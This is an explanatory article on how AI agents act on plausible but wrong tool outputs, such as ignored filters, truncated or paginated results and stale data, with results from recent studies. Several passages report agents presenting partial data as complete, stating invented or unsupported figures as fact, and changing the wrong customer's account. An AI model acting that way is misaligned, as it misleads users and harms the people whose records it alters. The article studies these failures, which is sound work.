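# Silent tool faults: how AI agents act on plausible but wrong tool outputs

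## What a silent tool fault is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs such as search engines, databases and code runners that fetch information or act on the world. A silent tool fault is a tool result that looks like a success but is wrong, out of date, incomplete, or answers a different query from the one the agent sent. The agent receives a number or a list in the format it expected, with no error message, so it continues with the task.

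### The agent loop

Agents run on a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then writes either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is only text containing the tool's name and arguments. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a final answer.

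So the model has no contact with the tool itself. What reaches it, in Codex, is an entry that holds the output and an identifier pairing it with the request. If the database skipped half its work, the model can learn of it only from something in that entry or from something it fetches later. The entry also stays. Each prompt normally contains the previous one unchanged as its opening part, so a wrong number that enters at the third call is still in front of the model at the thirtieth. (When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, and the number may survive there without the call that produced it.)

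### The catalogue example

In an invented example, an institute keeps a catalogue of 400 tissue samples. Of these, 120 are human, and 30 of those are from the liver. A user asks an agent how many human liver samples the catalogue holds. The agent filters the catalogue by species and tissue, and should get 30. Here are four ways it could get something else.

| What happens | Count | Kind of fault | What would expose it |
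|---|---|---|---|
| The service ignores the tissue filter | 120 | Answer to a different question | A count of all human samples, which is also 120 |
| The service sends only the first page, of 20 records | 20 | Incomplete | A request for the next page |
| The query reaches an old copy of the catalogue | 28 | Stale | The date of the copy |
| The catalogue's owners have widened the "liver" field to take in neighbouring tissue | 41 | Changed meaning | The new definition of the field |

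All four replies are well formed and give possible numbers, just as a correct reply of 30 would. The agent asked because it did not know the count, so it has no known value to compare the reply with. Even if it already knew there were 120 human samples, it could not strictly rule out any of the four. A reply of 120 would mean that every human sample came from a liver, which is odd but possible.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built a similar benchmark, in which agents must count how many of 400 catalogue records match two or three conditions. They conclude that no check on the response alone can detect faults like these, and that detecting them takes further queries, such as their count test, which compares a filtered count with related counts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, make the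 same point about empty results. A reply of zero may mean that nothing matched or that the server could not interpret the query, and the two replies can be identical.

An agent may catch some faults if the tool returns the records themselves instead of a bare count. With 120 full records, it could notice that many come from kidneys, which is why Dip and colleagues had their catalogue return only the count. Full records do not help with the cut page, because twenty genuine human liver samples look the same whether or not ten more follow. A programmer might find a round 20 suspicious, since services often use it as a page size, but that suspicion rests on experience with other services rather than on anything in the reply.

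### Kinds of silent fault

The table's four rows are not exhaustive. A tool can also be plainly wrong, as when an image recogniser takes a tomato for an apple or a range query counts one record too many. Li and colleagues split the "different question" row more finely. They compare three calls to the same service: without a given filter, with a valid value for it, and with a slightly altered value, such as a synonym or another date format. If the altered value returns nothing while the valid one returns records, they call it a silent empty. If it returns exactly what the unfiltered call did, the service has ignored the filter, and they call it a silent drop. If the result matches neither call, the service has read the value as something else, and they call it a silent coercion.

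Faults can enter at any point between the underlying data and the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biological databases and similar resources that agents reach through a platform called ToolUniverse, and confirmed 91 silent failures. They traced 52 to the API, which accepts requests to a resource from other programs, and 25 to the wrapper, the code that translates between the API and the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The audit started from problems that the tools' documentation suggested, so the counts suggest where such faults occur but not how often an agent encounters them.

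"Silent" covers two different situations in this literature, and the difference affects how to interpret any experiment. In the first, the tool reports no error, but a careful reader would see that something is wrong with the content. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of "unsignalled failure", including a bank balance that reads "#Zx!!", a value blacked out as "[REDACTED]" and a reply that breaks off before the requested value. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested "implicit failure", using results that contradict themselves, break physical laws or have nothing to do with the request. In the second situation, the content looks normal too. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) altered results while keeping their type and shape, for instance by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping one element from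 a list. An agent may read such a result correctly and still accept the error, as with the 28 liver samples, whereas missing "#Zx!!" is a failure to read.

### Explicit errors, invented facts and planted text

An explicit error is marked as an error in the reply to a tool call. Web services attach a numeric status to each reply, such as 200 for success, 404 for not found and 429 for too many requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has two further mechanisms, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). A protocol error means the request itself was at fault, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with a field called isError set to true and a message the model can act on, such as that a departure date must be in the future. The harness should pass tool execution errors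 on to the model. It may also pass on protocol errors, although the developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes these as errors the model never sees.

A silent tool fault is reported as a success, with HTTP status 200 or, in MCP, with isError set to false. MCP also lets a tool publish an output schema, a machine-readable description of its results' format, and recommends that the receiving software check results against it. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but it doesn't catch a wrong value in the correct format. If the schema requires a whole number, 120 passes even when the correct value is 30.

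Singh and colleagues call a fault silent only if the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the task, and nobody discloses the limitation to the agent or the user. Their example is a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records". The fault would not be silent if the reply noted that 9,000 more existed. The data would be just as incomplete, but the agent could take the missing records into account.

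Language models also invent facts, and a user who receives a wrong number cannot tell at a glance which of the two has happened. The difference is where the number came from. If the catalogue returned 120 and the agent reports 120, the agent has relayed its evidence faithfully. Li and colleagues insist that this is a property of the interface, not a hallucination. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, the balance field holds "#Zx!!" and the agent reports $4,182.30, a figure it has made up. A program that checks whether every number in the answer appears in the tool results would catch the $4,182.30 but not the 120.

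The "fabrication" rates in two studies can include cases in which the wrong content came from the tool. Sethi and colleagues count it as fabrication both when an agent invents a balance and when it repeats a corrupted one from the tool without a warning. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) defines fabrication as asserting a result the agent never obtained, but traces it to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it.

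Text planted by an attacker also reaches the model inside a normal-looking tool result. It is typically an instruction, hidden in a web page or document, meant to change what the agent does. A silent tool fault gives the agent a false premise but no instructions, and nobody is adjusting it to get past the defences. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 kinds of problem in agents' work, with a separate entry for faulty tool output, distinct from hallucinated facts, poisoned knowledge bases and external attack.

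An attack is harder to distinguish from an accidental fault when the attacker plants a false number instead of an instruction, because the result may be identical. Dip and colleagues included such a case, a service whose false counts agree with one another however the agent queries it, and their count test cannot detect it. A service can also pass this test without malice if it matches only the beginning of a word when it should match the whole word.

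### The formal version

The formal version of the idea comes from Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, who also gave language models a deliberately broken calculator to see whether they would notice. In their notation the model turns a task into a tool input $i$, and the tool $t$ returns an output $o$, from which the model forms its final answer $\hat{y}$. The context $c$ is everything else that informs the work: details of the task, the tool's documentation, earlier actions and their results. A star marks the value each of these ought to have, so $o^*$ is the correct output. An error matters when the distance between the returned and the correct output exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$, because the final answer then scores worse on the task:

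$$d(o, o^*) > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o) < s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o^*)$$

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot. If its task involves a tomato, an object detector that labels the tomato an apple makes the robot fail, while a mistake about the bread may do no harm.

The tolerance belongs to the task and not to the tool. If the user of the invented catalogue wants the exact count, $\varepsilon$ is zero and all four wrong numbers matter. Suppose instead that the user only needs to know whether there are at least 25 samples, enough for some study. Then 28, 41 and 120 all lead to the right answer, yes, and only 20 leads to the wrong one. The count of 120 is off by 90 and harmless; the count of 20 is off by 10 and is not. Plain subtraction is evidently a poor choice of $d$ here. Since Sun and colleagues do not fix one distance for all tasks,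 the inequality is better read as a statement that importance depends on use than as something one could compute for any tool. (A harmless 120 can also turn harmful later, if the agent writes it into a report and somebody else relies on the figure.)

Their second formula concerns where errors come from:

$$d(o, o^*) < \varepsilon \;\Leftarrow\; d(i, i^*) < \varepsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c, c^*) < \varepsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t, t^*) < \varepsilon_t$$

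The formula means that the output is close enough to correct if the input, the context and the tool itself are each close enough to correct. The accompanying text makes the stronger claim that the output is accurate "if and only if" all three conditions hold. The formula's one-way implication is safer, because a broken process can give a right answer by luck. For example, ignoring the tissue filter would do no damage if all the human samples happened to be liver samples. The stronger wording is still useful as a working rule, since an agent has grounds to rely on a result only if all three conditions hold.

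The old copy of the catalogue is a failure of the tool. The redefined "liver" field is a failure of context, if the agent's documentation still gives the old meaning. The ignored filter is harder to classify. If the documentation gets the filter's name slightly wrong, as in the case Dip and colleagues open with, the faulty context makes the input wrong, and the service accepts the bad name when it could have rejected it. Sun and colleagues observe that malformed inputs typically trigger an error message, so a service that accepts them is an exception. They treat noticing an error, finding its source and choosing a remedy as three separate problems.

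### Transient and persistent faults

A transient tool fault clears when the agent repeats the call, while a persistent one returns the same wrong result every time. ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, classifies faults by this distinction and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Its transient faults affect only the first call to a tool, but its persistent faults affect every call, so the agent must find another route or, if none exists, stop and report the problem.

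The message in an explicit error often shows whether the fault is transient or persistent. ToolMaze's transient errors include "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and its persistent ones "Tool Permanently Removed". A silent fault gives no such hint. All four faults in the catalogue example would most likely outlast the agent's task, though the old copy would presumably be refreshed at some point. A transient silent fault could occur if one part of the catalogue's database responded too late and the service returned a count without it, say 23. If a second call returned 30, the agent would know that something was wrong, but it couldn't tell from the two numbers alone which to trust.

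With a persistent fault, the second call gives 120 again, which can easily be mistaken for confirmation. Dip and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by sending every call twice and using the second response. On ToolMaze's one-time silent faults, agents completed 60.4% of tasks this way, compared with 47.6% using the checking harness that Dip and colleagues designed. On their own benchmark, where every fault persists, 74.4% of answers were wrong with the automatic repeat and 74.0% without it. Repetition is also risky when the tool does something other than look up data. The doubled calls repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

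## Services that ignore part of a request

In the catalogue example, the service ignored the tissue filter and counted all 120 human samples instead of the 30 from the liver. Many real web services also ignore part of a request, and one misspelled word in the request is enough to cause this.

### How a filter disappears

Many web services take search conditions as pairs of names and values at the end of a web address. A request to the invented catalogue might end in `?species=human&tissue=liver`. Suppose the agent writes `organ=liver` instead of `tissue=liver`. The service then works roughly like this:

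1. It splits the text after the question mark into pairs: `species` is human, `organ` is liver.
2. It looks up the names its programmers provided for, which are `species` and `tissue`. It finds a value for the first and none for the second. No line of the code reads `organ`.
3. Filters are optional, so the code treats a missing tissue as a request for every tissue and queries the database with one condition, human.
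4. The database counts 120 samples. Nothing has failed, so the service sends the number with status 200.

At the third step, the service can drop a badly formatted value. The filter's name is right, but the code cannot convert the value into something usable and carries on without the filter. Dip and colleagues found that iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, does this with dates written as DD/MM/YYYY. A well-formatted but unfamiliar value often makes the filter too strict instead. If the agent asks for `tissue=hepatic`, the service may search for exactly that word and return zero results.

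### Why services tolerate unknown input

Often the programmer never decided whether the service should ignore unknown parameters. FastAPI, a popular toolkit for building web services, ignores them unless the programmer forbids them. Its *Query Parameter Models* describes forbidding them as a special case, "probably not very common".

Services may also ignore parameters deliberately. The health data standards body HL7 publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging medical records, under which servers should generally ignore parameters they don't recognise. One reason is that software between the caller and the server may add parameters, so a strict server would reject callers who had made no mistake. The other is that callers can check which parameters the server used, because it must return a link listing them, which callers must review. Callers may also ask for strict handling, although the server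 doesn't have to comply.

The habit of ignoring faulty input is older than web services. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) discusses the "robustness principle" of early Internet engineering, which advised programmers to be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they receive. One version recommended silently discarding faulty input when in doubt. This made sense when specifications were ambiguous and systems had to work together anyway. But Thomson and Schinazi argue that tolerance lets errors become entrenched, until new software has to accommodate them too. They are writing about Internet protocols, but a search service has the same problem. If it starts rejecting stray parameters that old programs already send, those programs break.

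The developers of OpenStack, a cloud computing system, took the opposite view. Their guideline on OpenDev says that a server should return an error for an unknown parameter. It gives the example of a caller who types `nmae=foo` instead of `name=foo` and gets back every resource, not just the ones named foo.

Human developers make this mistake too, but they have a good chance of catching it. A developer typically writes a query once, runs it a few times and checks the results. If the count is the same for every tissue, that suggests the service is ignoring the tissue. Once the developer corrects the name, the program keeps sending the correct query. An agent writes a new query for each task and may use the first reply it gets. It may not even receive a list of the parameters used, if the wrapper between service and agent leaves that out.

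Even explicit error messages are often written for human readers. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined 150 widely used MCP servers. For credential errors, the servers' error messages recommended 67 next steps, of which 62 involved a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. An agent that can only call the server's tools cannot take any of those 62 steps.

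### Misspelled names

Dip and colleagues audited 15 public research services, including databases of genes, chemicals and scientific papers. They sent each a query with no filter, the same query with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. One wrong version for the gene database of NCBI, a US biomedical information centre, used `organism=human`, but the filter should go inside the search text as `human[orgn]`.

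Ten of the 15 services answered at least one wrong name with status 200 and exactly the unfiltered count. The other five returned an error. Here are five of the ten:

| Service | Count with the misnamed filter | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
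| GitHub search (software) | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

The last column depends mostly on the query. When a service ignores a filter, the count is too high by the factor the filter would have reduced it by, so a narrower filter on iNaturalist would have given a larger factor. The small factors are arguably more worrying because they are harder to notice. Someone who knows chemistry might question a count of 2.9 million compounds, but few people would question 18,185 sightings when the correct count is 11,212.

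A parameter can also get lost before it reaches the service. The programmer abloomston (2025) reported in August that the official TypeScript toolkit for building MCP tools silently ignored unknown parameters, so a tool ran with data missing. They proposed a strict setting, off by default so that existing code would keep working.

### Unrecognised values

Li and colleagues open *SilentProbe* with four calls to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. All four specify vice presidents, and the first three also specify companies with 51 to 200 employees. Each call returns status 200.

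| Call | Company size | Seniority | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `51,200` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| 2 | `51,200` | `vice_president` | 0 |
| 3 | `51-200` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| 4 | left out | `vp` | 160,884 |

The first call uses the service's own spelling and gives the correct answer. The second matches nothing because `vice_president` is not a term the service uses. The third writes the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma. You couldn't detect the error from its count alone, since there could well be 160,884 vice presidents at companies of that size. But the fourth call leaves out the size filter and returns exactly the same number, which shows that the service ignored the range in the third. If the first count is right, about 82% of the records in the third reply are for people at companies of the wrong size.

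Li and colleagues consider the third call more dangerous than the second, because a careful reader might question a zero. An agent can't avoid the problem by learning the right spelling once, because another service they tested returns zero even for `vp` and accepts `executive` instead.

To find out when services behave like this, they ran their three-call comparison on services from 27 vendors. They changed valid values in ways a language model plausibly might, using synonyms, plurals, different capitals or separators, and other ways of writing a number range. They also misspelled some parameter names. Because live data can change between calls, they sent each baseline query twice and discarded services whose baseline results weren't stable. That left 219 altered calls covering 71 parameters.

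Whether a call failed silently depended on how the service had published its rules. Some parameters have a machine-readable rule, such as a list of permitted values, and others have only a prose description. Excluding cases where the service interpreted the altered value correctly, none of the 111 calls that broke a machine-readable rule failed silently, compared with 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose.

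The zero is limited evidence about how the vendors behave. All calls went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one connection, and Monid's own software rejected 110 of the 111 before they reached a vendor. The result therefore shows that software can enforce a rule it can read, but not how the vendors would have treated those 110 calls. Monid also did not reliably catch misspelled names. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services, one rejected it and four ignored it.

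The sample is also limited to cheap, read-only services available through Monid, with which the authors are affiliated. They excluded 42 parameters for which even a valid value did not change the result. Some of those may be filters that the service always ignores, in which case the true rate of silent failure is higher.

Li and colleagues also examined 2,501 public service descriptions written in OpenAPI, a standard machine-readable format. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any rule that software could check. This low share overstates the danger, because many parameters, such as a free-text search box, need no rule. The permitted values were listed only in prose for 0.3% of parameters, compared with 2.4% among the services on Monid. Li and colleagues suspect that the problem is concentrated in descriptions that people write by hand for agents, because programs generate many of the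 public ones directly from the source code.

Dip and colleagues also tried mistyped values, such as a bad year or date, in correctly named filters. Europe PMC, GitHub search and iNaturalist dropped the filter in all 15 follow-up probes, five on each. Europe PMC, a database of biomedical papers, returned counts 19 to 40 times too large, while iNaturalist's were 1.1 to 1.5 times too large. Several other services used the bad value as given and usually found nothing, which Dip and colleagues count as correct behaviour. Li and colleagues would count a zero result as a silent failure if the altered value was a reasonable synonym, so the two studies' failure rates are not directly comparable. HL7's rules set a third standard, under which a server should return an error for bad syntax but an empty result for a code it doesn't know.

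### Page limits and missing fields

A service can also cut down a request that contains no misspelling. Dip and colleagues asked for more records per page than each service allows. Of the 14 services they could test this way, six returned fewer records than requested, with status 200 and no error. One of the six, the US medical trial register ClinicalTrials.gov, had correctly rejected the misnamed filters, so including it brings the number of services with at least one silent fault to 11 of 15. Semantic Scholar, one of the four without a fault, limited the researchers' requests so tightly that they could test it only for misnamed filters.

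Singh and colleagues found similar limits in ToolUniverse. Searches of EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data with more than 61,000 entries, return at most 1,000 rows. Other data is lost in the wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes. It omits the fields that describe a genome's quality, so an agent that requests a genome record cannot tell a good sequence from a poor one.

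The study started with a random sample of 63 databases and similar resources. An AI agent read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each and proposed possible failures, and a second agent ran queries designed to trigger them. The second agent ran four more queries if the first one showed the failure, and two more if it didn't. Two authors then checked 198 of these test cases by hand, covering 15 resources, and confirmed 91 (46%). At seven of the 15 resources, more than half of the suspected failures were real.

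Every test began with a suspicion, so the 46% doesn't measure how often ordinary calls fail. Singh and colleagues also describe their choice of the 15 resources as random in one passage and as based on documented problems in another. Choosing resources with documented problems would raise the rate. Some of the 91 cases don't involve ignored requests, because they concern functions that are available on a resource's website but that programs cannot call.

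### How often agents send such requests

All three audits deliberately tested for faults, so they show how services handle requests they can't fully process, but not how often agents send such requests in ordinary use. Without that frequency, nobody can work out how many everyday answers are based on results from a service that ignored a filter.

There is some evidence that agents send invalid parameters. On OpenAI's developer forum, the post *Agent ignores tool parameter names on first call* describes a ChatGPT agent that frequently sent `categories` where the tool defined `categoryIds`, then usually corrected itself on the second try. The developer gives no rate. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) lists invented parameter names among five kinds of parameter failure, but assumes that they stop the tool from running, whereas a service that ignores unknown names would still run. *The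 Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that a model made up 43% of the identifiers it sent to factory tools that accepted any text as an identifier, in a small experiment of 72 calls.

Li and colleagues gave twelve models tasks in everyday English, written to avoid the vendors' terms. One service's department filter accepted about 18 terms, but its description gave only one, "e.g. 'executive'". When the task called for a department whose obvious name was not among the accepted terms, the models chose an invalid term in all 88 attempts. With the full list in the machine-readable description, they made no such error in 89 attempts. They also did well when a prose description listed every term (9 failures in 178), and they needed no list for languages, because standard codes such as `en` are common knowledge.

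An incomplete list of filter options caused a different error. A car-sales service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested used cars in all 23 attempts. The service answered those requests correctly, so its results weren't limited to the certified cars the user wanted.

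Documentation appears to matter a great deal. Dip and colleagues had agents answer simple counting questions on nine of their 15 services. With accurate documentation, seven open models averaged 92.1% correct and three frontier models got every answer right. So when the documentation is accurate and complete, dropped filters can cause few errors on questions like these.

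## Truncated, paginated and empty results

Even when a service applies every filter correctly, the model may receive only part of the result. In the catalogue example, the search matched 30 human liver samples, but the service sent 20. Several programs handle a result before the model sees it, and any of them can shorten it.

### Where records disappear

Between the catalogue's database and the model, records can drop out at four points:

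1. The tool may ask the database for a limited number of rows, say 20. The database returns 20, and the tool never learns how many matched.
2. The service may split the result into pages. It sends the first page, often with a total or a flag showing that more exist, and the caller has to request the next one.
3. The harness may cut off any result that exceeds a fixed number of characters.
4. The harness may replace a result with a summary to save space in the prompt.

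*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a row limit in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search its archive. When searching for documents from 1920, the date search fetched at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 from that year. The code that wrote the message received only the fetched documents, so it could not report the total. For 90 different years, the archive held more matching documents than one search could return.

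Often the underlying service reports that more records exist, but the wrapper drops that information. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits that limit their results, 85 (40%) gave no sign that the list might be incomplete. In 73 of those 85, the service supplied a sign and the wrapper dropped it. For example, the payments company Stripe sends a `has_more` field with its lists, but one toolkit's `list_customers` tool leaves it out. One author checked 20 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 18.

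Harnesses shorten results too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that condenses each tool result to a summary of typically 50 to 200 characters. The harness moves very long output to a file and leaves a 500-character preview with the file's location. The full output is still available, but the agent has to decide to open the file and then find the right part. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which agents used a table of contents to choose which lines of a report to read. It found that this can reduce accuracy compared with pasting the whole report into the prompt.

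### What a cut at a fixed length deletes

Most tools return data as JSON, a text format that lists field names and their values in sequence. A given service normally writes the fields in the same order, so a harness that keeps only the first part of the text repeatedly deletes the same ones.

Suppose the catalogue returns its 30 liver samples in two lists, first 18 frozen samples and then 12 preserved in wax, and each record is 300 characters long. The reply is about 9,000 characters long. A harness that cuts it to the first 6,000 keeps all 18 frozen samples but only 2 of the wax ones. An agent looking for frozen samples will get the right answer, but one looking for wax samples will find 2 instead of 12. The cut also removes the closing brackets, so the text is no longer valid JSON. An ordinary program would reject it, but a language model can read what is left and carry on.

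Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured truncation in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from kernel traces (detailed logs of an operating system's activity). Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and every cut result became invalid JSON. Across 742 calls, one list of containers (isolated packages in which programs run) reached the model only 4.7% of the time, while another list in the same results reached it 99.3% of the time. Both lists would have fit, since the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in.

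The agent's accuracy followed the same pattern. When a fault started a new process during the trace, the evidence was in the list that the harness kept, and the agent diagnosed 40 to 55 out of 60 correctly, depending on the application. When the fault was in a container that was already running, the evidence was only in the list that the harness usually deleted, and the agent got 0 to 24 out of 60. This doesn't prove that deleting the list caused the failures, because faults in running containers may also be harder to see in a trace.

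To separate the two explanations, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then restored only the truncation, keeping the agent, model, tools and task the same. In another condition, they kept the truncation but reversed the order of the fields, so that the harness deleted the list naming the faulty process. They used faults that started a new process, with five recordings and three runs on each.

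| Harness | Correct diagnoses | Median tool calls | Median results cut per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 |
| With the cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 |
| With the cut and reversed fields | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 |

They had predicted that the reversal would lower accuracy. It did remove the faulty process from every listing the agent received, but the agent still found the process in sorted tables. It was the busiest process in the trace, with 14% of all kernel events, so it came near the top of every sorted table the agent made, and truncation keeps the top. Truncation led the agent to make 28% more tool calls, or 43% more with the fields reversed, but did not make its answers wrong.

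If a fault is less conspicuous, the agent might have no other way to find it when the output is cut. Sehgal and colleagues also used a trace from a real deployment of 21 containers, in which the faulty container was one of five similar ones, each with about 1.4% of events. The harness kept 6,000 of the listing's 33,370 characters, so the model received 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late one. The agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the truncated output. This suggests that the cut mattered, but if it made no difference, all three successes would still fall on the repaired side by chance about one time in eight.

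Some agent frameworks also cut tool output. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven frameworks and found that langchain-core has a function that keeps only the first 500 characters, while smolagents deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three of the seven don't cut tool output, which avoids this problem but can overfill the context window.

### Whether agents request the rest

A page limit does no harm if the agent requests the next page. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) looked for such requests in the logs of their own MCP middleware. The middleware connects coding agents to services such as project trackers and shortens long replies. Replies exceeded 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in 37% of the calls to one tool and 28% of the calls to another, but the agents never requested the second part of any reply.

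Petrova and colleagues did not confirm the absence of second-page requests in two other sets of logs, which outside teams supplied. Those logs did support some of the paper's other findings, on the order in which file searches list results. The zero count therefore applies to one piece of middleware, and may partly reflect how that middleware shortens replies and tells the agent it has done so.

In a separate test, Petrova and colleagues gave five models a bug report and a list of files, and asked which file contained the relevant code. A better ranking put the right file first in about 70% of cases instead of 50%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 percentage points, because the models could find the file anywhere in the list. So for an agent that reads only one page, the record's presence on that page matters more than its position.

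The newest models fetch the remaining results when the tool output shows that there are more. Zhao and colleagues gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. The search returned one reservation, a total of 2 and a flag showing that there were more results. The 36 older agents fetched the second record in only 30% of runs. They went ahead with the action in 74% of the runs where they didn't fetch it and 8% of the runs where they did. Most could state the total correctly when asked, so they had read the number but not acted on it. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra fetched the second record every time and never acted on the first record alone.

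But when the search returned one reservation without a total or a flag, those three models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness on a customer service benchmark after adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. The lookup tool returned only the first match, so the agents could not have discovered the second customer by reading the output more carefully. When the first match was the wrong customer, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol changed the wrong person's account in 18 of 80 conversations, about the same rate as the older agents.

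A warning in a tool's description is easier to overlook than one in the result. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested agents on office tasks with search tools that return at most five results, a limit stated in their descriptions. The best agent completed 98% of the tasks, but leading models still occasionally assumed that the five calendar events they received were the only ones.

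In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) studied what agents do when the harness marks a tool result as truncated. In 600 published runs of coding agents built on two open-weight models, they found 518 truncation markers among 56,164 tool results. The agent's next action was a narrower query after 76.9% of the 468 markers that came with advice, such as to narrow the search, and after 44.0% of the 50 markers without advice. No agent repeated the same command. The advice may well help, but Kumar and Pandey did not assign it at random, so the two groups could differ in other ways. They also did not check whether the agents recovered the missing content.

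To test the effect of wording, Jeffries gave three models the archive's search results with the original message and let them answer once without further tool calls. In 62% of answers, the models presented the shortened list as complete. None of the answers did so when the message gave the true total and warned that the list was incomplete.

### False answers from partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, compares partial data with other kinds of tool fault. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files, databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative route to it. When the agent makes a particular call, a program injects one of nine faults. Some faults clear on half of the repeat attempts, while others never clear.

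Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. Another model compared each final answer with the known one. It marked the answer as correct, as an honest failure (the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result) or as a fabrication, meaning that the agent stated something wrong or unsupported as fact. Here are five of the nine faults:

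| Fault | False answer | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, the agent received only half of the rows, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Denied permission was much harder to recover from, but agents usually reported it honestly.

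The 38.3% is probably too low for agents that actually received incomplete data. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault fired, it had no effect, for instance because the result was a single row that the program couldn't shorten. On the other hand, none of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026. DeepSeek-V4 did best overall, giving false answers in 5.5% of all faulted runs, but in 27.2% of those with partial data.

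Different faults affect different tools and tasks, so the table alone can't show that the content of the reply causes the difference in results. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only the content of the reply.

| What the call returned | False answer | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
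| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Honest failures hardly changed. The refusal mainly turned false answers into correct ones, presumably because an agent that knows it has no data looks for another source, which this testbed always provided. The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's rate of false answers fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

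Kaynar and colleagues blame these false answers on "silent ingestion", in which the agent builds its answer on the faulty data without repeating the call or mentioning a problem. They contrast this with the idea that agents make things up after many failed attempts. In 91% of the runs where a call returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all.

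The comparison between 7.0% and 20.7% is weaker than it seems. Calls that return partial data never fail visibly, so all those runs count as having no retries and raise that group's false-answer rate. Repeating the call wouldn't have supplied the missing rows either, because the fault was persistent. There is better evidence that noticing the fault matters: when the agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning, false answers with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. An instruction never to invent values didn't help (40%), which makes sense if the agent believes its data is complete. A monitor that checked the agents' work reduced the rate only to 32.1%.

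Truncation has a very different effect when the gap is visible. When Sethi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a reply that broke off before the requested value, only 3.5% of its answers were dishonest. That reply contained no value to pass on, whereas an agent given half a revenue table can still add up the rows and report the wrong total.

### Three meanings of an empty result

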